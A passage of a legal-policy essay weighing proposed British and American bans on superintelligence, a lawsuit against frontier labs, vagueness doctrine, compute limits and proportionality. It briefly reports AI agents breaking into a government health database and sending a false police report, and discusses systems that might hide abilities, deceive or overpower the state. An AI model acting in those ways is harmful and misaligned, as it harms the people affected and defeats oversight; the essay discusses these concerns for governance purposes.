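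One reply is that everyone imposes risks on strangers without asking. Drivers might kill pedestrians, and travellers might spread a new virus. If people needed everyone's consent before taking any risk, they could do almost nothing. But most people accept the risk from drivers because they benefit from driving too, and because the state tests and licenses drivers. They also accept it because insurers compensate the injured, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction.

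Developers can also dispute the size of the risk. Amodei's 25% is a personal guess that things will go really badly, which could happen without everyone dying. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Governments allow aircraft and medicines, although nobody can predict everything about them, because people can assess and manage the risks. That is a fair point about control, but aircraft makers have to give a regulator evidence of safety before they carry passengers. Developers who have publicly warned of catastrophe can hardly complain when legislators ask them for similar evidence.

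A ban also imposes risks without consent, including on patients who might die waiting for a cure that superintelligence would have found. These risks matter a great deal if the danger from superintelligence is small, but a large danger favours caution, because researchers might still find the cure later or with less dangerous AI, whereas nobody can recover from extinction.

Even Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who wanted a very small state, thought that a community could forbid some risky activities but should compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages. A government that followed Nozick might pay for researchers to retrain, which would cost little compared with the size of the industry.

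The argument from imposed risk shows that governments should not simply leave the matter to developers, but not that they should choose a ban over safety tests or strict liability for harm. Governments also cannot get the consent of everyone at risk. A vote is the nearest substitute, but American voters cannot consent for people in other countries, whether Congress forbids superintelligence or allows it.

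### Statutes, ministers, promises and judges

A statute has the best claim to democratic authority. Legislators have to debate it in public and vote on the record, and citizens can remove them at the next election. Congress may soon have another chance to act, because Democrats won back control of it in November, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

But a party can win an election without winning support for a particular ban. According to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an opinion piece in favour of prohibition, Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. Voters who supported that promise did not necessarily want to make superintelligence a crime, so a Labour government would still have to argue openly for a ban.

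Legislators can get help with the science and still make the decision themselves. Lord Hunt reminded the Lords of Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which in the 1980s recommended that researchers keep human embryos alive for no more than 14 days. Researchers could then manage only about two days, so the committee set the limit before anyone could exceed it. Parliament later put the limit into law. Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, supported a similar commission on superintelligence.

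A broad act that lets ministers fill in the details is quicker to update. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary could add new skills and accelerants with Parliament's approval, which would widen what counts as a crime. The Home Secretary answers to Parliament, but MPs normally have to accept or reject regulations as a whole, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979. Ofcom, the communications regulator, uses codes of conduct to govern online services, but Lord Stevenson said these lack the authority of an act of Parliament, take too long to develop and often face legal challenges. It would be fairer to let ministers decide technical matters, such as how suppliers record compute, but require a new act of Parliament before anyone can go to prison for something new.

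Companies can also promise to restrain themselves, as leading American developers did in the voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. Because the companies agree to the rules, nobody has to justify coercing them, but the public has no vote on the promises and little recourse if a company breaks them. A promise between competitors may also be illegal. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of their paying subscribers. If Congress required the slowdown, the companies could obey without making a deal with each other.

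The remaining route is through the courts. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit, and to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI. If it succeeded, the lawsuit would stop most frontier development in the United States, although the head of the Alliance had wanted something milder than the Sanders bill.

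The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they consider unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The day after they sued, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

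A court has some advantages over a legislature. The judge must hear the companies' side, examine evidence under agreed rules and give reasons, and a higher court can correct mistakes. The plaintiffs can also point to people whom AI agents have already affected without their consent. They say one agent gained access to an Australian government health database and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

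But Hetzscholdt thinks it will be much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology than to show that AI is dangerous. California's legislators passed the Unfair Competition Law, but they were not deciding whether to ban superintelligence. Only San Francisco's voters elect the judges of its Superior Court, so nobody else affected by the order could vote them out. The order would also bind only the companies in the suit, so a rival could continue the same work, which looks like the unequal burden Aquinas objected to. A judge could more easily justify a narrow order to stop a company's agents from breaking into other people's computers, because that enforces a rule legislators have already made.

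### Would the companies write the rules?

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gets lawmakers or regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Some chief executives of large AI companies now support slowing down, which makes people suspicious. Their companies already have powerful models and millions of customers, so they might benefit from a rule that kept every company at its current position. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders.

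The economist Bruce Yandle described how people with different motives can support the same law. Baptists wanted to stop Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted to stop them so that they could sell more of their own. The bootleggers' support gave legislators a good reason to check who would profit, though it did not prove the Baptists wrong.

The leading developers are unlikely to profit from an outright ban on superintelligence. They have invested heavily in more capable AI, and S. 5493 would dissolve companies that break the ban. Regulatory capture is a greater danger in the charter system that would follow the bill's pause. A large company can pay lawyers and safety staff to prepare an application, while a small competitor may give up. Many of the experts the new department would need would have worked for the companies they regulated, and might hope to return. The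 court order sought in San Francisco could also protect incumbents if it held each defendant to its own best model, which would keep the market leader ahead.

Companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate them, and they have many ways to stay close to ministers. Early in the Lords debate, Lord Hunt welcomed a government scheme, backed by $1 million from Meta, to bring AI experts into Whitehall to improve public services. He had just thanked ControlAI, which drafted the British bill and, like the companies, is unelected, for its support.

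Outside groups often draft bills, which legislators can reject or amend. But legislators should know who wrote each clause and who would gain from it. If established companies propose a licensing system, legislators could insist that it cover the models those companies already run and charge small companies lower fees. An established company that supported the system only to keep out competitors would then have much less reason to want it.

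## Whether people can know what is forbidden

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence but opposes attacks on the people who are trying to build it. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) explains the difference. It cites a joke by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that people who won't pay tax are fined, then jailed, then shot if they try to escape. Yudkowsky accepts that all law rests on force in this way. But he argues that people in a well-run state, unlike a bandit's victims, know they won't be shot if they pay their taxes. The force comes from a few sources, such as the country and the city, and an ordinary person can learn their rules.

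Yudkowsky argues that a ban on superintelligence would add very little to what nearly everyone must not do. Most people can easily avoid smuggling computer chips or building a secret data center. Private violence would frighten people without preventing anything. If somebody stopped one researcher or ruined one company, others would buy the same chips and carry on, so only a rule that binds everybody could work.

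Some readers doubted that violence fails so reliably. One pointed to the American revolutionaries, and another suspected that successful violent movements hide what they did afterward. But neither explained how an attack on one laboratory would stop the others.

Yudkowsky concedes that predictable force can still be "terribly unjust". A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest knows exactly how to avoid punishment, but is still being robbed. Yudkowsky also describes an ideal state and admits that not every country resembles it.

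The first commenter on the essay agrees that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but sees no reason to assume that states punish predictably and everyone else does not. In the 1620s and 1630s Charles I of England jailed people without stating a charge and raised taxes without Parliament's consent. The commenter argues that when Parliament later fought him, its force was legitimate because it kept to norms that the Crown was breaking. Modern states can be capricious too, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

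Parliament is an awkward example, because it was already part of the state and did not always keep to those norms. In 1641 prosecutors were struggling to prove that the king's adviser, the Earl of Strafford, had committed treason, so Parliament passed an act condemning him to death by name. The case doesn't justify a lone attacker with a petrol bomb. But the commenter is right that force isn't predictable just because the state uses it. Yudkowsky's argument supports a particular ban only if people can tell what it forbids and officials keep to its terms.

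### Eight ways to fail at making law

Lon Fuller had accused Hart of ignoring the morality of order. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he worked out what that morality requires. He invented a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Fuller drew a principle from each failure, and the town with the fire ban could break all eight.

| Fuller's principle | How the town could break it |
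|---|---|
| Make general rules | The mayor decides fire by fire who deserves a fine |
| Publish them | The council keeps the ban in a locked drawer |
| Apply them only to future conduct | In August the council fines people for fires they lit legally in May |
| Make them clear | The council forbids "irresponsible warmth" |
| Avoid contradictions | One rule orders farmers to burn diseased straw and another forbids it |
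| Ask only what people can do | The council fines people when lightning sets their trees alight |
| Keep the rules fairly stable | The permitted hours change every morning |
| Enforce them as written | The police ignore the mayor's bonfires and fine people for candles |

Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely at any one of these eight principles had failed to make a legal system at all, rather than making a bad one. Every real state falls short of them to some degree. Hart replied that poisoners also have principles of good workmanship, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit, and nobody calls those a morality. He had a point, since the council could follow all eight principles and still ban only the fires of families it disliked. Any ban should meet the principles, but meeting them does not prove that it is just.

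Both AI bills easily meet some of them, because they set general rules for future conduct. But the British draft has an odd timing problem. Its offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, while section 23 gives the Home Secretary six months to set up a scheme that lets developers report accidents without fear of prosecution. A laboratory that found in the fourth month that its new model had become much better at hacking might therefore have to choose between confessing to a possible crime and hiding a danger.

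The clarity of the bills is a bigger worry, and it is also the principle that courts are most used to enforcing.

### What courts demand

American judges can strike down a criminal law for vagueness under the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law must give people fair notice of what is illegal, and it must not let police and prosecutors decide that for themselves. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy law in Jacksonville, Florida, that covered people "wandering or strolling around from place to place without any lawful purpose". Police had used it to arrest two white women and two Black men who were driving to a nightclub together.

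A more recent case is closer to the AI bills. A federal law imposed at least 15 years in prison on people caught with a gun after three violent felonies, and its definition of a violent felony included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors counted Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. To decide whether that crime qualified, judges had to imagine a typical case of possession and guess how dangerous it was. They kept disagreeing, and the Supreme Court struck the clause down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Four years later, in a case about a similar clause, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "a vague law is no law at all", a more practical version of Augustine's saying that an unjust law is no law.

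But the court in *Johnson* saw little wrong with asking a jury whether what a defendant actually did created a substantial risk. Laws against price-fixing are also fairly open-ended, and people go to prison under them. Judges tend to tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses, which can pay for legal advice, and when prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

In Britain the main protection is Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that it also requires that people be able to foresee what is criminal, with a lawyer's help if necessary. Laws that apply to professionals can meet this standard fairly easily. Michel Cantoni, who managed a French supermarket, was convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacist's licence,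 although French courts disagreed about whether products such as vitamin C counted as medicines. In 1996 the European court ruled against him because a manager who took good advice should have seen the risk of prosecution.

A British court that found the AI bill too vague could not strike it down. It could try to interpret it more narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do. However, Article 7 is one of the few rights that governments may not suspend even in war or another public emergency, so ministers could not use the danger of extinction to excuse a vague offence.

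Vague offences let officials punish whatever they disapprove of, including things that the people who drafted the offence may never have had in mind. Supporters of a ban on advanced AI may still feel little sympathy for companies that want to know exactly how close they can get to building something that might kill everyone. Lord Morris expressed a similar attitude in 1972, when he remarked that people who skate on thin ice can't expect a sign marking the spot where they will fall in. He was upholding the conviction of a magazine's publishers for conspiracy to corrupt public morals. They had printed advertisements from gay men looking for partners, two years after Parliament had legalised sex between men in private, and could reasonably have thought that this was legal.

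### A definition that arrives too late

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, by a technology lawyer, explains what is wrong with the simplest kind of ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can), which forbids any system that would cause a catastrophe. If a law defines the forbidden system as one that leads to human extinction, nobody can show that a system meets the definition before the extinction happens.

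The British draft is not quite as bad. ControlAI's text covers any system able to cause serious damage to national security by overcoming the government, the police or the armed forces, whether or not it has done so. In principle somebody could establish that ability beforehand. In practice the developer would have to build the system to find out whether it could defeat the army, and a clever enough system might hide that ability. The second American definition, which covers systems that could disempower humanity, has the same defect. Under either definition, a developer who wants to obey the law learns only after a training run whether it produced a forbidden system.

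Another uncertainty comes from an earlier summary of the American bill, in which Sanders and Casar said the ban would cover a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities. Suppose a company releases a model that falls well short of human abilities, and a year later a student publishes a simple method that makes it much more capable. The company has done nothing new, but its model may now be illegal. Under that wording, whether a company may keep a model on its servers depends partly on discoveries that other people have not yet made.

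The lawyer therefore wants legislators to ban dangerous steps before the harm happens, as they do in other areas of law. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American exporters can break the law by sending restricted software abroad without a licence, whatever they intended. The lawyer also wants *strict liability*, under which prosecutors or regulators would not have to prove intention or carelessness. That is harsh, but it is more tolerable if the ban is so clear that nobody could break it by accident. It would be indefensible if the ban were vague and carried a long prison sentence.

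### Banning what could lead to superintelligence

Both bills restrict traits that appear before superintelligence does, to warn developers before it is too late. This works only if developers can recognise the traits.

As Reason argues, the American version seems to cover systems already in use, because its sponsors said in their press release that today's models have two of the listed traits, hacking into computers and automating AI research. A company might dispute whether its model "greatly" accelerates AI research, but the bill also covers the capacity to automate that research, without any such qualifier.

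If this reading is right, the American bill is very broad, but in this respect it isn't vague. The companies would know that their current models were illegal. But they cannot be sure the reading is right. Judges interpret the words of a statute and usually give little weight to its sponsors' press releases, and a model that writes half of a research program automates some of the research but not the whole process. The phrase "could lead to" adds to the uncertainty. If it only introduces the six listed traits, it does little harm, because a jury can watch a demonstration of, for example, a model breaking into a computer. But if prosecutors could use it to add a seventh trait, jurors would have to guess whether an ability of an existing system might contribute to a machine that nobody has built. That is even more speculative than imagining a typical case of owning a shotgun. A court that wanted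 to save the bill would probably limit the phrase to the listed traits.

Reason also points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Casar now wants a separate, narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. AI already writes code that other AI systems use, and engineers have used software to improve software for decades, so a short bill would need a careful definition even more than a long one.

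The traits suggested by the lawyer who criticised outcome definitions show how difficult this is. They include systematic deception and the ability to acquire resources on a large scale. The lawyer offers them only as illustrations, and neither is much more precise than the traits in the bills. It is unclear, for example, how many lies make deception systematic.

### Who has to prove the risk

In Britain, prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Several provisions of ControlAI's draft make this easier, and each leaves researchers less able to tell whether their work is legal.

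Suppose a security researcher trains a model to find flaws in software, hoping for a small improvement, and tests afterwards show that it breaks into 30% more of the practice targets. The court will presume a substantial risk only if that improvement is "material". The draft defines a material improvement as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but only for the section on official precautions. It leaves the word undefined for the main offence, which carries a life sentence.

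The Home Secretary can set thresholds for what counts as material, but the draft treats them as evidence, not conclusive proof. The researcher could stay below every official threshold and still have to argue in court about whether the work was material.

Some of this is defensible. Only the developer knows what went into a training run, so if it kept poor records, prosecutors might never be able to prove the risk. A presumption gives developers a reason to test their systems and record the results. The European court allows presumptions against an accused person within reasonable limits, if the law takes account of what is at stake and lets the accused mount a defence.

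British judges have also softened several laws that seemed to make defendants prove their innocence. They have sometimes held that the accused only has to point to some evidence for a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. They might well do the same with section 22, which requires employees to show that they could not reasonably have known about their company's offence. But a junior engineer deciding whether to accept a job offer cannot rely on a ruling that no court has made. Parliament could easily write this lighter burden into the bill.

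The May draft also contains at least six faulty cross-references, some of which would change the law's effect if read literally. The misdirected fine in section 20 would apply to breaches of the Home Secretary's own duty to keep reviewing the reasons for the official precautions. The error in section 6(5) is more serious. That subsection was evidently meant to ensure that Parliament votes on any new "accelerant", or forbidden research aim, but it refers to regulations made under itself instead of under subsection (4), which contains the power to add accelerants. The sentence seems to have come from section 5, where the numbering is right. Read literally, section 6(5) would leave new accelerants under the draft's default rule, and the Home Secretary could create a crime with a maximum sentence of life unless Parliament objected.

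It is unclear whether these errors remained in the introduced version. The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from that version differs from the May text by one word, so someone had edited the wording since May, but they may not have checked the numbering. Judges can correct obvious mistakes in a statute, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2000. But it warned that courts may decline to do so when the statute creates crimes, because people should be able to rely on the wording of a criminal law.

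### Counting operations instead

A limit on compute avoids most of these problems. Developers can estimate how many operations a training run will need before they start it, and an inspector can check the number afterwards. A company limited to 10^25 operations does not have to interpret the phrase "greatly accelerate" to follow the rule.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* nevertheless predicts that policymakers will fall back on compute limits if nobody gives them anything better. Once a number becomes the rule, companies will design their work to stay under it, much as multinationals legally avoid tax. A developer might split one large run into two, or use an existing model to train a smaller one that is almost as good.

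A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off legislators face. Developers in one country plan to do 100 large training runs next year. Ten would produce dangerous systems, but nobody yet knows which ten.

| What the law forbids | Dangerous runs it prevents | Harmless runs it prevents | Can developers tell beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems able to overpower the state | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | No |
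| Systems with traits that could lead to superintelligence | 8 of 10 | 30 of 90 | Often not |
| Runs above 10^25 operations | 6 of 10 | 15 of 90 | Yes |
| Runs above 10^24 operations | 9 of 10 | 50 of 90 | Yes |

The ban on traits prevents more dangerous runs than the higher compute limit, but it also prevents twice as many harmless ones. Prosecutors would have charged only five of the 30 developers whose harmless runs it prevented. The other 25 gave up because their lawyers could not promise that they were safe from prosecution, and no court record will show that they did. Better drafting or official advice could let most of these projects go ahead without allowing any dangerous runs.

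Clearer wording would not save the harmless projects that a compute limit prevents, because the limit is already clear but measures computation rather than danger. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 operations prevents three more dangerous runs and 35 more harmless ones. If one dangerous run might kill everyone, cancelling 35 harmless projects is a small loss by comparison, but failing to stop the tenth dangerous run, which stays below both limits, is then a very serious failure.

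The compute limit also becomes less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations this year would take about 9 × 10^24 next year. If four of the six dangerous runs above the higher limit used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, their developers could do the same work legally within a year, and the limit would prevent two dangerous runs instead of six.

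Legislators could keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME* in 2023, but each cut would cover more harmless work and make it harder for developers to plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead combines its limits with restrictions on research that would make them obsolete. Someone would then have to decide which research brings superintelligence closer, which would bring back the uncertainty that a numerical limit was supposed to remove.

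In nuclear arms control, the lawyer's favourite model of a law with bright lines, international inspectors use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to judge how much missing material would matter. A bomb can be made with less, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Staying below the figures would not make such a bomb legal for most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to make a nuclear weapon of any size.

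Legislators could use compute in the same way for AI. A developer planning a run above the limit would have to apply for approval, and it would be a crime to go ahead without approval or to break its conditions. Experts could argue about deception and hacking before the run, when an honest developer risks only a refusal, and the jury would only have to decide whether the developer had permission. The charter system that would follow the American pause comes close to this, but the bill keeps its separate ban on traits, so a developer with a charter might still be unsure whether an approved model was illegal.

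A licensing system would be no more predictable than a vague statute if officials could refuse anyone for any reason. The judges in Bernstein's encryption case objected to officials having unlimited discretion and no deadline. An AI licensing department would need published criteria, a time limit and an appeal. Licensing would also miss dangerous runs below the compute limit, so legislators would still need a rule for small projects, and they would have to define what it forbids in words rather than with a number.

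## Testing whether a ban is proportionate

A clear rule can still take away far more freedom than the danger justifies, as a year-round ban on outdoor fires in the town would. Courts in many countries use the test of proportionality to deal with this problem. The version British judges now use comes from a case about an Iranian bank.

In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered every financial firm in the country to stop doing business with Bank Mellat because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank sued, and in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) the UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four. Nobody doubted that hindering an Iranian bomb was a good aim, but the majority thought it arbitrary to single out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. The dissenters would have left the choice to the Treasury.

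The judges disagreed about the result but agreed on the test, which Lord Reed, a dissenter, had set out. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes its four steps, which a court takes in order:

1. Proper aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Necessity: could the government have done something less intrusive "without unacceptably compromising" the aim?
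4. Balance: does the harm to people's rights outweigh the good that the measure is likely to do?

The test does not apply to absolute rights, which no aim can justify violating. Singh (2016), an English judge, gives freedom from torture as an example. If someone stole a dangerous model, the police could not torture a researcher to find out where it was, even to save millions of people. Freedom of expression and the right to property, which an AI ban would most obviously restrict, are not absolute.

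A British court could not strike down an AI ban for failing this test or for being vague, so MPs have good reason to apply the test themselves before they vote.

### Would a British ban reduce the danger?

The British bill easily passes the first step. In the Bank Mellat case, Lord Sumption ranked preventing nuclear proliferation alongside suppressing terrorism, and stopping a machine that could overpower the state is at least as important. People who think such a machine will never exist can agree, because this step concerns how important the aim is, not how likely the threat is.

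Suitability is also easy to establish in court, because the measure only has to further its aim logically. Judges have let governments restrict cigarette sales on fairly unconvincing evidence. ControlAI's draft bill would help prevent superintelligence in Britain, because it threatens developers there with life imprisonment. But a superintelligence built in California could kill people in Leeds just as easily. MPs should therefore judge the bill by whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, which is a much harder test.

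Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would have a practical effect. If the company gave up its most ambitious projects, its rivals would have one fewer competitor and might hurry a little less. If it moved those projects to California, the danger would be about the same, and British officials could no longer inspect them. The company would have to move more than its servers, though, because the draft law might still cover a project in San Francisco if managers in London approved each stage.

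ControlAI clearly knows that a national ban is not enough, because its draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year about it. A government that has stopped its own companies is more convincing when it asks others to stop theirs. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, then spent decades pressing other countries to follow. Their ships kept carrying enslaved people across the Atlantic until the 1860s.

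However, the comparison makes the AI bill look better than it should. Each slaving voyage that was prevented spared the people it would have carried, even if other ships still sailed. But if one developer builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, the other developers' obedience to the law will have saved no one. A ban that stops most developers but not all of them may only delay that outcome. The delay could still be very valuable, provided researchers use it to work out how to control such a system.

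An American ban would do more, because most of the leading laboratories are American. According to Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the bill also seeks a worldwide ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, nonetheless opposes it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". His objection is strong but applies only if other countries don't join the ban, and neither Congress nor Parliament can make them join by passing a bill.

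Another doubt is whether violations can be detected. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, points out that a satellite can spot a large data center but cannot tell whether it is training an AI or streaming films. He says that assuming it must be training an AI is like assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. This is a good argument against relying on satellites, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft treaty, which would put large clusters of chips under direct monitoring.

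### Would something less restrictive work?

Well-meant laws often have difficulty passing the necessity test, because there is nearly always a milder option. US Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun remarked that a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" not to think of something a little less drastic, and Lord Reed quoted the remark as a warning. An alternative counts against a ban only if it would protect people about as well.

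Under the British draft, the Home Secretary must keep the burden of official precautions proportionate to the risk and explain to Parliament why they restrict no more than they need to. Civil penalties and emergency directions must also be proportionate. Oddly, nobody has to consider proportionality before charging a researcher with the main offence. The draft has no expiry date and offers no licence for the forbidden work, so a laboratory that could prove beyond doubt that it could control a superintelligence would still commit a crime by building one. Parliament would have to decide whether the ban itself was proportionate when it passed the bill.

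Licensing is the most obvious alternative. Marcus borrows a version from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. Before building anything more intelligent, general and autonomous, they would have to demonstrate "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align, control and oversee it. Marcus prefers this to a ban that only Congress could lift, because it gives companies a reason to work on safety.

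If nobody can meet that standard today, this licensing rule would stop the same projects as a ban, but developers would have to persuade officials rather than a legislature to let them proceed. Supporters of a ban can fairly say that officials are easier to pressure or mislead, and that one bad licence might lead to everyone's death. But legislators can also repeal a ban for bad reasons, and a wealthy industry would lobby them to do so.

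Outside audits are milder still, though much depends on what happens when a company fails one. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the plans sharply different, because OpenAI's evaluator could not block a model's deployment, while under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse it, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wants the government to have these powers over models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but he also warns against heavy-handed regulation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

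A government power to block deployment would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before the model was on sale. Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, partly addresses this by proposing evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. That would give evaluators time to find some problems, but if they found one that nobody knew how to fix, the wait would help only if the government could extend it.

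At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed *capability limits* in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. These limits would allow systems that both bills forbid, so they can substitute for a ban only if the safeguards work.

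Setting the limits also requires a way to measure models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Perplexity is precise and easy to calculate, but like the weight of cocaine in the crack law, it is only a stand-in for danger. A developer could hold a model's perplexity steady and still train it to become much better at breaking into computers.

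Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Its signatories wanted this as well as legislation, because AI was moving faster than legislatures could. That is a sensible reason, but such an agreement would expose the companies to more antitrust suits.

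All of these alternatives depend on somebody recognising a dangerous system in time. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not take that chance and should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. But a ban also depends on recognising dangerous work, since inspectors have to know which projects to stop. Kaplan argues in *Persuasion* that no test can separate research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related work and take today's best models off the market. If he is right, supporters of a ban have to defend something much broader than a ban on superintelligence.

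A *temporary pause* passes the necessity step more easily than a permanent ban. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that most of what OpenAI's plan would need does not exist yet, including agreed thresholds and institutions to assess models. Since no less restrictive alternative is available yet, a government can stop the most dangerous work while it builds one. The argument for the pause weakens as the regulator becomes competent. Marcus sees arguments on both sides but accepts that a pause may be necessary, possibly for a number of years. The American bill combines a pause with a new regulator, but its ban on superintelligence would remain however good that regulator became.

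In the Bank Mellat case, the judges ruled against the Treasury partly because it gave the bank no chance to respond before the order took effect. ControlAI's suspension notices would similarly let the Home Secretary halt one company's work without hearing from it first. A court would probably expect the minister to listen to the company unless there was no time. If the minister suspended one laboratory while three others continued the same work, the company could also argue, as the bank did, that it had been singled out without good reason.

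### American courts and computer code

American judges don't usually follow these four steps. They first decide how strictly to review a law, based on the right it restricts. Most business regulation gets *rational basis* review, under which judges uphold a law if there is any rational reason for it, and the companies challenging it nearly always lose. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the government needs an important aim and must not restrict much more than that aim requires. Under *strict scrutiny*, it needs a compelling aim and generally has to use the least restrictive means, so judges could strike down a ban if a licensing system would work instead.

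Laws that restrict speech because of its content get strict scrutiny, so it matters whether computer code is speech. The ruling for Daniel Bernstein did not last, but other courts have since considered the question. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. In his case, a federal appeal court held in 2000 that source code deserves some protection as speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

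The following year another appeals court upheld an order against Eric Corley, whose magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech, but they applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did when run, not the information it conveyed to readers.

An AI model has a weaker claim to count as speech than either program. Its trained parameters are billions of numbers that no programmer can read, and people share them almost entirely for what they do. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat even a chatbot's output as speech. Training a model looks even less like speech, and a court might well treat it as conduct, like running a chemical plant. A scientific paper that explains how to train a model, however, is clearly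 speech.

Courts have allowed governments to restrict even speech on national security grounds. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar information. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices assumed that the law restricted speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. They gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security, although much of the predicted harm had not yet happened.

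An American court would therefore probably uphold a ban on training the most dangerous systems, if the law was clear enough. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case against somebody who published a paper. The British draft could raise the same problem, because a paper showing how to make models much better at a listed skill might count as facilitating superintelligence. ControlAI mentions freedom of expression only in its definition of manipulation, which excludes cases where an AI merely persuades people to express an opinion. Researchers who publish their methods get no similar protection.

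### Putting numbers on the balance

Suppose a ban passes the first three steps. A judge or legislator still has to decide whether the safety it buys is worth the liberty it costs. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make this less mysterious with what he called the weight formula:

(I1 × W1 × R1) / (I2 × W2 × R2)

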